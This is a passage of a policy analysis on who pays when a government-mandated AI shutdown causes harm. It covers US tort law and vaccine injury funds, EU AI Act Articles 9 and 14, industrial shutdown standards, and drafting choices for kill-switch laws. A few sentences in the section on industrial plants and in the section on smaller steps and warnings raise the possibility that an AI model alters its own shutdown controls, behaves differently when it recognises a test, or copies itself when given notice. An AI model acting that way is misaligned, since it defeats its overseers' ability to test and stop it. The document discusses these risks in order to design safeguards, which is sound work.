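A directive takes full effect in a country only when that country writes it into national law. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on December 4 that the Austrian government had not yet sent its bill to parliament. Until the directive becomes Austrian law, an injured Austrian generally cannot use it directly against a private company, although courts must read existing law in line with it as far as they can.

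The European Commission also proposed a separate AI liability law in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on a company's fault, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return in October 2026, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act mostly regulates what companies must do and gives an injured person no general right to damages.

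### The government that gave the order

The government is the hardest of the possible defendants to sue, even though it seems the natural one to pay when its own rule or order caused the harm. The United States cannot be sued without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for many careless acts by federal employees, but with broad exceptions. The main exception covers discretionary functions, meaning decisions that involve judgment about public policy, and it applies even if the official used that judgment badly. The Act also excludes claims over what employees do with due care to carry out a statute, even an invalid one, and claims for damage caused by a federal quarantine.

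*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) limited the exception for discretionary decisions. In 1979 Kevan Berkovitz, a two-month-old baby, took a dose of oral polio vaccine and caught polio, which left him almost completely paralysed and unable to breathe on his own. His family alleged that one agency had licensed the vaccine without receiving required test data, and that another had released a batch that failed its safety standards. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue. The exception does not protect an official who fails to follow a specific mandatory rule, because the official has no discretion to ignore it. If the official has a choice, the exception applies only if it is the kind of choice that rests on public policy.

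The person suing has to identify a rule that the official broke. This is much easier if the law requires the official to run three checks before acting than if it only requires the official to act "proportionately."

A business could also argue that the government has taken its property and must pay for it under the Constitution. The precedent is unfavorable for businesses whose supplier is under government orders. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, and one of the company's customers, Omnia, lost a valuable contract as a result. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government had prevented the contract from being carried out but had not taken it, and so owed Omnia nothing.

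Contractors can sometimes share the government's protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and its co-pilot drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a military supplier is not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. The majority reasoned that suppliers would otherwise pass the cost of lawsuits back to the government, and juries would second-guess military decisions.

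An AI developer under a general safety mandate would struggle to meet that test, because it sells to the public rather than to the government and a rule such as "be able to stop the model" is not a precise specification. The warning condition is still relevant, because it denies protection to a company that keeps quiet about a danger in what the government has asked for.

A company that the government compels to act is not guaranteed reimbursement if harm results. The government used the Defense Production Act to make chemical companies produce Agent Orange, a herbicide, for the Vietnam War. Veterans who blamed it for their illnesses sued, and the manufacturers settled in 1984 for $180 million. Two of them asked the government to repay their costs. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused by six votes to two. The Act protects companies from damages for obeying orders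 made under it, but the Court held that this defence does not require the government to reimburse a company that pays anyway.

### How vaccine makers came to have a fund

The Cutter disaster of 1955 led to one of the first big American lawsuits over a vaccine. The families of two children paralysed by live virus in Cutter's polio vaccine went to trial in California. In 1958 the jury found that Cutter had not been negligent, since it had followed the methods of the day, but had broken an implied promise that the vaccine was safe. It awarded the families about $147,000, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 1960. From then on, vaccine makers knew they might have to pay for injuries even if they had been careful.

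In 1976 insurers were unwilling to cover the swine flu vaccination campaign. To get the vaccine made, Congress let people sue the government instead of the manufacturers. About 4,000 people filed claims, many of them over Guillain-Barré syndrome.

A crisis over the whole-cell vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP) led to a permanent fund. Parents blamed the vaccine for seizures and brain damage. Manufacturers faced nine lawsuits over it between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American producers stopped selling it. The third, Lederle, estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. The lawsuits nearly removed a useful vaccine from the market, though many of them may have been mistaken, since later studies found little good evidence that it caused lasting brain damage.

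The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 protected vaccine manufacturers from most lawsuits and set up a fund for people injured by vaccines. The fund pays without proof that anyone was careless, an arrangement called no-fault compensation. The programme opened in 1988.

In the United States, a tax on vaccines funds compensation for people injured by them. The tax is 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against, so a dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine carries a tax of $2.25. Until Congress set this single rate in 1997, the tax ranged from 6 cents for a vaccine against diphtheria and tetanus to $4.56 for one that also covered pertussis (DTP), roughly in line with the number of claims Congress expected each vaccine to produce.

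A claimant files a claim against the Secretary of Health and Human Services in the US Court of Federal Claims, and an official called a special master decides the case. The programme has a table that lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after vaccination each must begin. If the claimant's injury fits the table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Otherwise the claimant must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury, with a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

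Successful claimants receive their medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. For a death, the fund pays $250,000. Congress set both figures in 1986 and has never raised them for inflation. The fund also pays claimants' lawyers, even in a losing case, if the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

By 2025 the programme had compensated about 12,000 claims, paying out more than $5 billion, and had dismissed somewhat more claims than it compensated. Since 2006 it has compensated about one person for every million doses distributed. This rate does not measure how often vaccines injure people, because some injured people never claim, and most payments come from settlements in which the government does not accept that the vaccine was responsible. The Act set a target of 240 days for a decision, but contested cases often take years.

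### What the immunity covers

*Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) settled how far vaccine manufacturers are protected from lawsuits. Hannah Bruesewitz was six months old in 1992 when she began having seizures soon after a dose of the DTP vaccine. A month before her parents filed their claim, the government removed her condition from the injury table. A special master later rejected the claim, and the family sued the manufacturer, arguing that it should have sold a safer design.

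The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to two that the Act bars every claim that a vaccine's design was defective. People can still sue over a badly made batch, and in some cases over inadequate warnings. Manufacturers are therefore immune from liability for the inherent risk of a correctly made vaccine, but not for an error like Cutter's.

Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, pointed to other pressures to improve vaccines, including the FDA's approval process, reports of side effects and the health department's duty to promote safer vaccines. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the ruling left nobody to make manufacturers adopt better designs as science advanced.

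The record gives each of them some support. Japan had used a gentler whooping cough vaccine since 1981, but American infants did not get one until 1996. American manufacturers were slow both during the years of heavy litigation and afterwards. The later switch to injected polio vaccine followed a change in official advice, which suggests that regulators can partly substitute for lawsuits if they act promptly, though in polio's case they took many years.

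Vaccines and drugs for declared emergencies come under a much less generous scheme. A 2005 law, the PREP Act, protects those who make, distribute and administer them from lawsuits, except over deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. An injured person has one year from receiving the product to ask the health department for compensation. The department reviews its own decisions, and claimants cannot appeal to a court. It pays nothing for pain and suffering or for lawyers. People filed about 14,000 claims over COVID-19 vaccines and other pandemic products, and by 2025 the scheme had paid only a few dozen. Many claims were probably unfounded, late or incomplete, but with so few paid, it is hard to describe the scheme as a fair exchange for losing the right to sue.

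A bipartisan proposal in 2023 would have moved COVID-19 vaccines into the main programme, raised its payments and added special masters. In July 2025 the Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called that programme broken and promised to fix it. The same month Representative Paul Gosar introduced a bill to end the manufacturers' immunity. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes the department's plan of October 2026. The plan could also affect compensation, because the Secretary can add injuries to the table by regulation and the new research could supply reasons to do so.

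Adding well-supported injuries would spare some families years of argument, but adding unsupported ones could empty the fund. More than 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism, and special masters rejected the test cases in 2009 and 2010 for lack of evidence. Paying 5,000 claims at $1 million each would cost $5 billion, more than the roughly $4 billion the fund held in 2025.

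### What the AI bills provide

None of these arrangements exists for AI safeguards. The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, would fine a company for disobeying a shutdown order. Unlike the Defense Production Act, it would not protect the company from lawsuits for obeying an order. It also would not compensate anyone the shutdown harmed. Under the bill, freedom of information laws would not cover nonpublic information that companies send the government. Victims could still demand documents in a lawsuit, but they would find it harder to learn before suing whether a case was worth bringing.

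The AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*), a general liability bill that Senator Dick Durbin introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. It would let injured people sue developers in federal court for careless design, poor warnings, broken promises or a dangerous defect. Its rule on compliance follows the traditional American one almost word for word. A system that breaks a safety regulation would count as defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses. If the system complies, a court may consider that but would not have to treat it as proof that the system isn't defective.

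To prove that a design was defective, the victim would usually have to show that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative. For a shutdown control, that might be one that warns customers first and then shuts the system down in stages. The bill would also forbid developers from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract. It would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could provide stronger protection.

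California came close to giving certified AI companies immunity. Under the first version of SB 813, a company could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a state-approved private body had certified its system, unless the claim alleged intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that immunity weakens the incentive to be careful and makes injured people "absorb losses for which they are not responsible". It also noted that the bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. Both the state's Chamber of Commerce and its consumer lawyers opposed the bill.

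By May 2025 legislators had weakened the bill's proposed immunity to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The law Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 dropped the presumption too. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, under which a company's voluntary audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that its AI caused harm. This is roughly the ordinary American rule.

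Another California law of September 2026, SB 1119, lets children sue if they suffer actual harm because a companion chatbot's operator broke the law's rules. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that the other AI and privacy bills of that session left enforcement to public officials. A teenager harmed by a filter that did exactly what the law required could not sue under SB 1119 and would need some other claim.

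### A hospital loses its AI service

Suppose an American hospital uses a large AI model to watch patients' records for signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. At two in the morning, the Secretary of Homeland Security orders the developer to shut the model down, under a law like the AI Kill Switch Act. The developer obeys within minutes. Because the warning service has stopped, a nurse notices one patient's decline three hours late. The patient suffers brain damage that will cost $4 million in care and lost earnings. A week later, the Secretary admits the order was a mistake.

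The patient must first prove that the outage caused the injury. Even without it, the system might have missed the sepsis, or the treatment might have failed. If an earlier alert would have given the patient only a 30% chance of avoiding brain damage, many American courts would award nothing, because the outage probably made no difference. Others would award partial damages for the lost chance.

The developer's best defence is that federal law required the shutdown, so a claim that it should have refused would almost certainly fail. A claim about how it carried out the order has a better chance. Perhaps the order allowed hospitals an hour to switch to a backup, and the developer had never built a way to give them that hour. The developer's contract with the hospital probably limits what it owes the hospital, but the patient never signed it. The model also may not count as a product under state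 law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a companion chatbot go ahead, but other courts may disagree.

The government's best defence is the discretionary function exception, which protects policy judgments such as whether an AI system has become dangerous and how drastic a response is proportionate. *Berkovitz* would help the patient if the Secretary had skipped a compulsory step, such as the bill's required consultation with other officials. But the patient would also have to show that the consultation would have prevented the order, and that state law would make a private person liable for similar conduct.

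Lack of evidence could be another obstacle. The government did not publish its June 2026 order against Anthropic, or the reasons and legal basis for it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would at least require a report to Congress, though not necessarily a public one.

That leaves the hospital, which owed the patient reasonable care and, after June 2026, should have known that a government order could remove an AI service without notice. The patient has a good claim if the hospital had no backup and had cut nurses because it trusted the software. But if it had a sensible plan and the nurse did a reasonable job on a difficult night, the hospital probably owes nothing.

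The patient could therefore lose against all three, even though everyone agrees that the shutdown was a mistake. Health insurance would cover some of the care, and the family would pay for much of the rest.

The patient would have a better chance of compensation in Europe. The maker of the warning system could be liable if the system became unsafe when it lost the model. According to the directive's explanations, a product that depends on an internet connection may be defective if it does not remain safe when the connection fails, and a court could reason the same way about a missing AI model. The compliance defence would do little to help the maker, because the order required the model to stop, not the warning system to fail without alerting anyone. The hospital could not recover any of its lost income under the directive.

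### Immunity with a fund, or ordinary liability

A fund would serve this patient better than any of these lawsuits. It would pay whether or not anyone was careless, as long as the shutdown caused the injury. Causation would be easier to establish than for most vaccine injuries in one respect, since records would show the minute the service stopped and what happened to the patient afterwards. Such funds usually come with immunity for the companies, and the main objection is that immunity would give them less reason to make the safeguard safer.

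The effect depends on how victims fare in court and how the fund charges its members. Suppose that five similar developers each cause $10 million of harm a year through abrupt shutdowns, and that each could cut this to $4 million by spending $2 million a year on a gentler control. The spending is plainly worthwhile for society, but with these made-up figures a company would gain from it under only two of four arrangements:

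| Arrangement | Company pays without the gentler control | Company pays with it | Saving | Worth $2 million to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits, and every victim recovers | $10 million | $4 million | $6 million | Yes |
| Lawsuits, and a quarter of the losses are recovered | $2.5 million | $1 million | $1.5 million | No |
| Fund, with the five sharing the cost equally | $10 million | $8.8 million | $1.2 million | No |
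| Fund, with each paying for its own harm | $10 million | $4 million | $6 million | Yes |

In the third row, one company's improvement lowers the total bill by $6 million, from $50 million to $44 million, but its own share falls by only a fifth of that reduction. The flat vaccine tax has the same weakness, since a manufacturer that makes a safer vaccine pays the same 75 cents.

Ordinary liability gives good incentives only if victims can win, and the hospital case suggests that many would not. A fund that charges each company for the harm it causes gives incentives as good as perfect lawsuits would, and it pays people faster. But each company's harm is hard to measure, especially when few shutdowns have happened. The government also causes some of the harm from a mistaken order, and charging it all to the developer would let the officials who made the mistake off too lightly. Making the government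 pay might do little to change that, because a central federal fund, the Judgment Fund, pays most damages under the Tort Claims Act. The agency responsible usually loses nothing from its own budget.

Lawsuits can also force a company to reveal what it knew, an advantage the table leaves out. A no-fault fund doesn't need that information to pay claims, so it could compensate hundreds of people for the same flaw without anyone finding out that engineers had warned about it.

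Immunity for obeying an order to use a safeguard is easier to justify than immunity for the safeguard's design. A developer that faces a fine if it refuses the order and lawsuits if it complies may hesitate in a real emergency. Since it has no lawful alternative to complying, making it pay damages would not improve its choices next time. Liability for the design, however, could lead it to build a safeguard that causes less harm.

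The argument for shielding vaccine makers from liability is also weaker for AI. Congress protected them because they were leaving the market, and a vaccine shortage would have killed children. There is no sign that AI developers would stop selling their models because of liability for harm caused by shutdowns. If that changed, or if insurers refused to cover developers as they refused to cover vaccine makers in 1976, the case for immunity would be stronger.

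A very large accident may cost more than the company responsible can pay. One answer is compulsory insurance, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether it would also make AI safer. Insurance can make a company careless, since somebody else pays for its accidents, but an insurer can counter this by charging risky companies more, inspecting them or refusing to cover them. Critics point to insurers that cut their prices to win business, or rewarded companies for completing checklists rather than reducing risk. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expects the greatest benefit for rare catastrophes and much less for ordinary product accidents, where customers already push for safety. He favours a specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers, that would cover a few large companies for catastrophic risks.

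American nuclear power already works partly in this way. Each plant must carry $500 million of insurance, and if an accident causes more damage than that, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. But the industry owes nothing beyond that limit, and Congress decides whether to compensate victims for the rest.

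An insurer that had to pay for both runaway AI systems and mistaken shutdowns would have a reason to want a control that worked in emergencies and rarely activated otherwise. Under the AI Kill Switch Act as introduced, by contrast, a developer knows what it could be fined for doing too little to stop a system, but not what a court would make it pay for a mistaken shutdown.

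## How can a mandate be written to limit the risk it adds?

Compensation reaches people only after a safeguard has hurt them. Whoever drafts the mandate can prevent some of those injuries, but most protections cost money or slow the safeguard down.

### Results or methods

A legislature can require a result, such as stopping a model within ten minutes, or prescribe the method. If the law sets only the result, developers will probably build different controls, so one flaw is less likely to disable them all. But such a law needs a test of compliance, and a poor test can make a product more dangerous, as the early airbag test did. A law that prescribes the method is easier to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a company has installed the required part.

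Good performance standards take time to write. The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems and relies on standards bodies for the technical detail. The standards were late, and the EU gave this as a main reason for postponing the requirements. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, could also leave companies without guidance, because regulators would have 90 days from enactment to require a shutdown capability but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down.

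A sensible compromise is for a mandate to require a result, and to prescribe a method only where one method is clearly safer. For example, it could prohibit a shutdown control from depending on the passwords of the system it stops, which would restrict developers very little.

### A stopped system can still be dangerous

Suppose an AI system that runs a town's water supply, including the pumps and chlorine levels, starts behaving strangely. An operator presses the stop button, which an engineer could have designed in several ways.

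The button might cut the power to everything, including the pumps. The hospital would then lose its water, and dirty groundwater could seep into leaking pipes as the pressure fell.

A mandated safeguard might stop the AI but leave its last instructions in force. If an AI-controlled system was adding 10 grams of chlorine a minute to water flowing at 10,000 litres a minute, each litre contained 1 milligram. When the flow drops to 1,000 litres a minute overnight, the same dose gives 10 milligrams a litre, twice the World Health Organization's guideline value.

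Or the button might hand control to a simple backup device that keeps the pressure steady and adjusts the chlorine to the flow.

The AI stops in all of these cases, but only the backup device brings the water supply to a safe state, one in which it can remain without endangering anyone. Which state is safe can depend on the emergency. If someone has poisoned the reservoir, the pumps may have to stop after all.

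The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* lists critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. The waterworks AI would very likely count as high-risk because its failure would endanger people's health, but a program that only scheduled the pumps to save electricity might not.

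The article does not define a safe state. A provider could argue that "the system" means only the AI software, which is harmless once it stops giving instructions. On that reading, even the button that leaves the chlorine running would comply. But the article's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the better reading includes the water supply. A drafter could remove the doubt by naming the process the AI controls.

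The article also lets the provider either build an oversight measure into the system or identify one for its customer to install. This helps here because the waterworks owns the pumps and may be better placed to provide the backup device. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. They must also help staff understand the system's limits, override its output and avoid trusting it too readily, since an operator who assumes the AI must be right is unlikely to intervene, even with a button for doing so.

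### How industrial plants shut down

Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with this problem for decades. An international standard, IEC 61511, covers the automatic systems that shut them down in an emergency. The standard requires engineers to first specify the safe state for each hazard, how quickly the system must reach it, and how often the system may shut the plant down by mistake.

They must also look for conditions that are safe separately but dangerous together. One unit can safely send its gas to an emergency flare, but several units doing so at once may overload it. Similarly, one hospital can switch from a stopped AI model to a backup service, but the service may fail if every hospital switches at once.

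The standard grades shutdown functions by how often they fail on demand. At the lowest grade, a function must work at least nine times in ten, and each higher grade allows only a tenth as many failures. Regular testing matters because a valve that has stood open for years may have stuck without anyone noticing. If hidden faults develop at a rate of λ per year and staff test the valve every T years, a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. The chance that the valve fails when needed is therefore roughly:

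λ × T ÷ 2

With a fault rate of 2% a year, that chance is about 1% if staff test the valve every year and 5% if they test it every five years.

A full test can interrupt production, so engineers sometimes test a valve by closing it only part of the way. This shows that the valve can move, but not that it will seal. An AI developer could practise a shutdown on a few servers with little disruption to customers, but the drill would not prove that the developer could stop all of them.

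Industrial plants normally keep the shutdown system separate from the everyday controls, with its own sensors, controller and valves. Otherwise one fault could both cause an emergency and disable the shutdown system. For AI, a separate shutdown control would not run on servers the model could alter, use logins the model could change, or rely on the model's own reports of what it was doing.

Separation also needs good security. In 2017, hackers planted software later called Triton in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Somebody had left the controllers' key switches in the position that allowed reprogramming. A mistake by the hackers made the controllers shut the plant down, which led investigators to the software. If the attack had worked, the hackers could have kept the safety system from responding to a real emergency.

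A mandate could require a company to verify every shutdown order through a second channel and to have two employees approve a full shutdown. Both precautions take time, so the company might let one employee slow the model while the second is on the way.

The industrial comparison has limits. Engineers can estimate λ from the records of many similar valves, while AI shutdown controls are new and change often. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which a valve cannot do.

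### Who should test, and for what

A company that tests its own safeguard, or pays someone else to, has a reason to prefer a reassuring result. Rif Saurous, who works for the AI evaluator METR, told California legislators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to Lost Coast Outpost. California's advisers recommend that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. This should make auditors more independent, but an assigned auditor may know less about a system than one the developer has worked with for years.

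The tests should measure harm as well as success. A shutdown drill could record how quickly the model stops, how many unrelated customers lose service, and whether their backups work. A company will be reluctant to run such a drill if every fault it discovers could lead to a fine. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this, because a technical defect is not a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. But a shutdown control could then stay broken for a month without penalty.

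### Weighing the measures together

The European Commission's *Article 9* comes closest to requiring companies to count the risks that safeguards add. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, learn from data on real use, and adopt suitable measures.

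Under paragraph 4, the provider must consider how the Act's requirements affect one another. For example, a detailed log helps staff notice faults but could be stolen, and hackers could also use a remote stop button. The provider must find "an appropriate balance" in how it meets the requirements, but it may not drop one because it conflicts with another.

Paragraph 5 then requires that the remaining risk be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The overall test matters because a measure can reduce one hazard while adding another. Suppose a stop button reduces how often the waterworks AI adds a dangerous amount of chlorine from 1% of years to 0.2%. But staff also stop the system needlessly in 4% of years, and one in ten of those stops causes an equally serious loss of water pressure, adding a 0.4% annual risk.

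A provider that looked only at chlorine would report that the button had cut the risk by 80%. The total risk has really fallen from 1% to about 0.6%, a cut of 40%. If a backup device prevented nine out of ten of the pressure failures, the total would fall to about 0.24%. (All these figures are invented.)

Under the article, the provider should also first remove or reduce a risk through design as far as technically feasible, then control what it cannot eliminate and give users the information they need. The provider must test the system before selling it, using measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance, so that it cannot pick a pass mark after seeing the results. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

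Article 9's main weakness is that it sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk and lets the provider judge first whether a risk is acceptable. It also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It would mostly not cover a hospital's decision to cut nursing staff because it trusts the software.

### When the European rules apply

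Neither article applies yet. Like the Act's logging rules, they will apply to listed uses such as critical infrastructure from December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, a delay of 12 months.

AI in machinery, such as a factory robot, now comes under a separate law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must add the AI Act's main high-risk requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028.

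The exemption for existing designs could keep them on sale for years after these dates, because a provider qualifies by lawfully selling even one unit of a model before the deadline. The exemption spares companies the cost of rebuilding existing products, but it also gives them a reason to put off a major safety improvement, because a significant design change ends it. For a city-run waterworks, the exemption might last only until August 2030, the deadline for systems meant for public authorities.

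### Smaller steps, exemptions and warnings

Graduated responses limit the damage from a false alarm, but each one is another control to secure and test. A company that can slow a model, disable its tools, suspend a customer and shut everything down needs at least four kinds of drill. The extra work is easiest to justify for responses the company expects to use often.

Exemptions can be abused. If hospitals kept their access during a shutdown, for example, an attacker could try to use a hospital's account, and other customers would have a reason to call themselves essential.

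Exemptions can remove a protection where mistakes matter most. Article 14 of the EU AI Act forbids acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control or asylum work. The waiver saves time, but a false match in those settings can lead to someone being detained.

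For a hospital, a warning and a working backup are often better than an exemption from a shutdown. An hour's notice might be enough to switch to another model, but it would also give a runaway agent an hour to copy itself. A mandate could require notice by default and let an official skip it after recording why waiting would be too dangerous. In some cases, the company could cut the agent's internet access immediately and still give hospitals an hour's notice.

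The backup needs enough capacity for everyone who will use it at once, and it should not share the fault that caused the shutdown. An older version of the same model is convenient but might have the same fault.

### Finding mistakes and ending them

The AI Kill Switch Act does not require anyone to report the harm that a shutdown causes. Even the report to Congress after an order would not have to mention a patient who died because a hospital lost its software.

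A better reporting duty would cover injuries and serious disruption caused by the safeguard, how often it activated, and how many customers each activation affected. Without those totals, regulators would struggle to judge how common a problem was, as they do with VAERS, the American vaccine reporting system. Companies may still hide harm for fear of lawsuits, so California's advisers propose extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may be more willing to speak.

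Quick review limits the damage from a mistaken order. A shutdown order could expire after three days unless an official renews it with fresh reasons. The government would then have to justify keeping the model off, instead of the company having to justify turning it back on. But an official could miss the deadline while the model was still unsafe. An automatic hearing within three days, with the order staying in force until the decision, would avoid this but could prolong a mistake. Customers should be able to give evidence at the hearing, since they may know more than the developer about who is being hurt.

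The mandate may also need an end date, because the balance of risks can change, as it did for oral polio vaccine. An expiry date makes legislators review the law, but a useful law could lapse because they were busy or deadlocked. In the EU, some of the Commission's powers to change details of the AI Act last five years and renew automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. Automatic renewal prevents an accidental lapse but makes it easier to renew a bad rule without much thought.

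### Can a safeguard have too many conditions?

A reasonable objection to careful drafting is that every condition adds another reason not to act. If five people must approve a shutdown and each has a 95% chance of answering within ten minutes, the chance that all five answer in time is only about 77%. A company that wants to keep a profitable model running can also use each condition to dispute a shutdown order.

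Most of the conditions can be met before or after the emergency. A company can test and secure the control, arrange backups and identify vulnerable customers beforehand, and officials can investigate mistakes afterwards. During the emergency, people mainly have to check that the order is genuine and choose the smallest step likely to work. An industrial shutdown system, for example, can close a valve in seconds even though it may take months to specify and test.

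This does not fully answer the objection, because long preparations can delay the mandate itself, as they have in Europe. A legislature could first require a basic control with a few essential protections, then add the rest on fixed dates.

The table compares the three sets of rules on these choices. California has published recommendations rather than a bill, so its legislators would still have to settle many of the details.

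| Drafting choice | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result or method | Mostly results | State standards, still to be written | Results, with technical standards to follow |
| Graduated steps | Regulators must consider them | To be settled | Oversight in proportion to risk |
| Exemption for endangered services | None | To be settled | None from the stop requirement |
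| Security of the safeguard | No specific duty | State security standards | General cybersecurity duty |
| Testing | Checks after an order | Demonstration and independent audits | Before sale |
| Reports of harm from the safeguard | Not required | To be settled | Only if it counts as a serious incident |
| Notice and backup | Notice after an order; backup optional | To be settled | Safe state, but no notice period |
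| Review of a stop | Fast, but only for the developer | To be settled | No special process for an operator's own stop |
| Revision or expiry | Yearly updates, no expiry | To be settled | Continuous risk review, no expiry |
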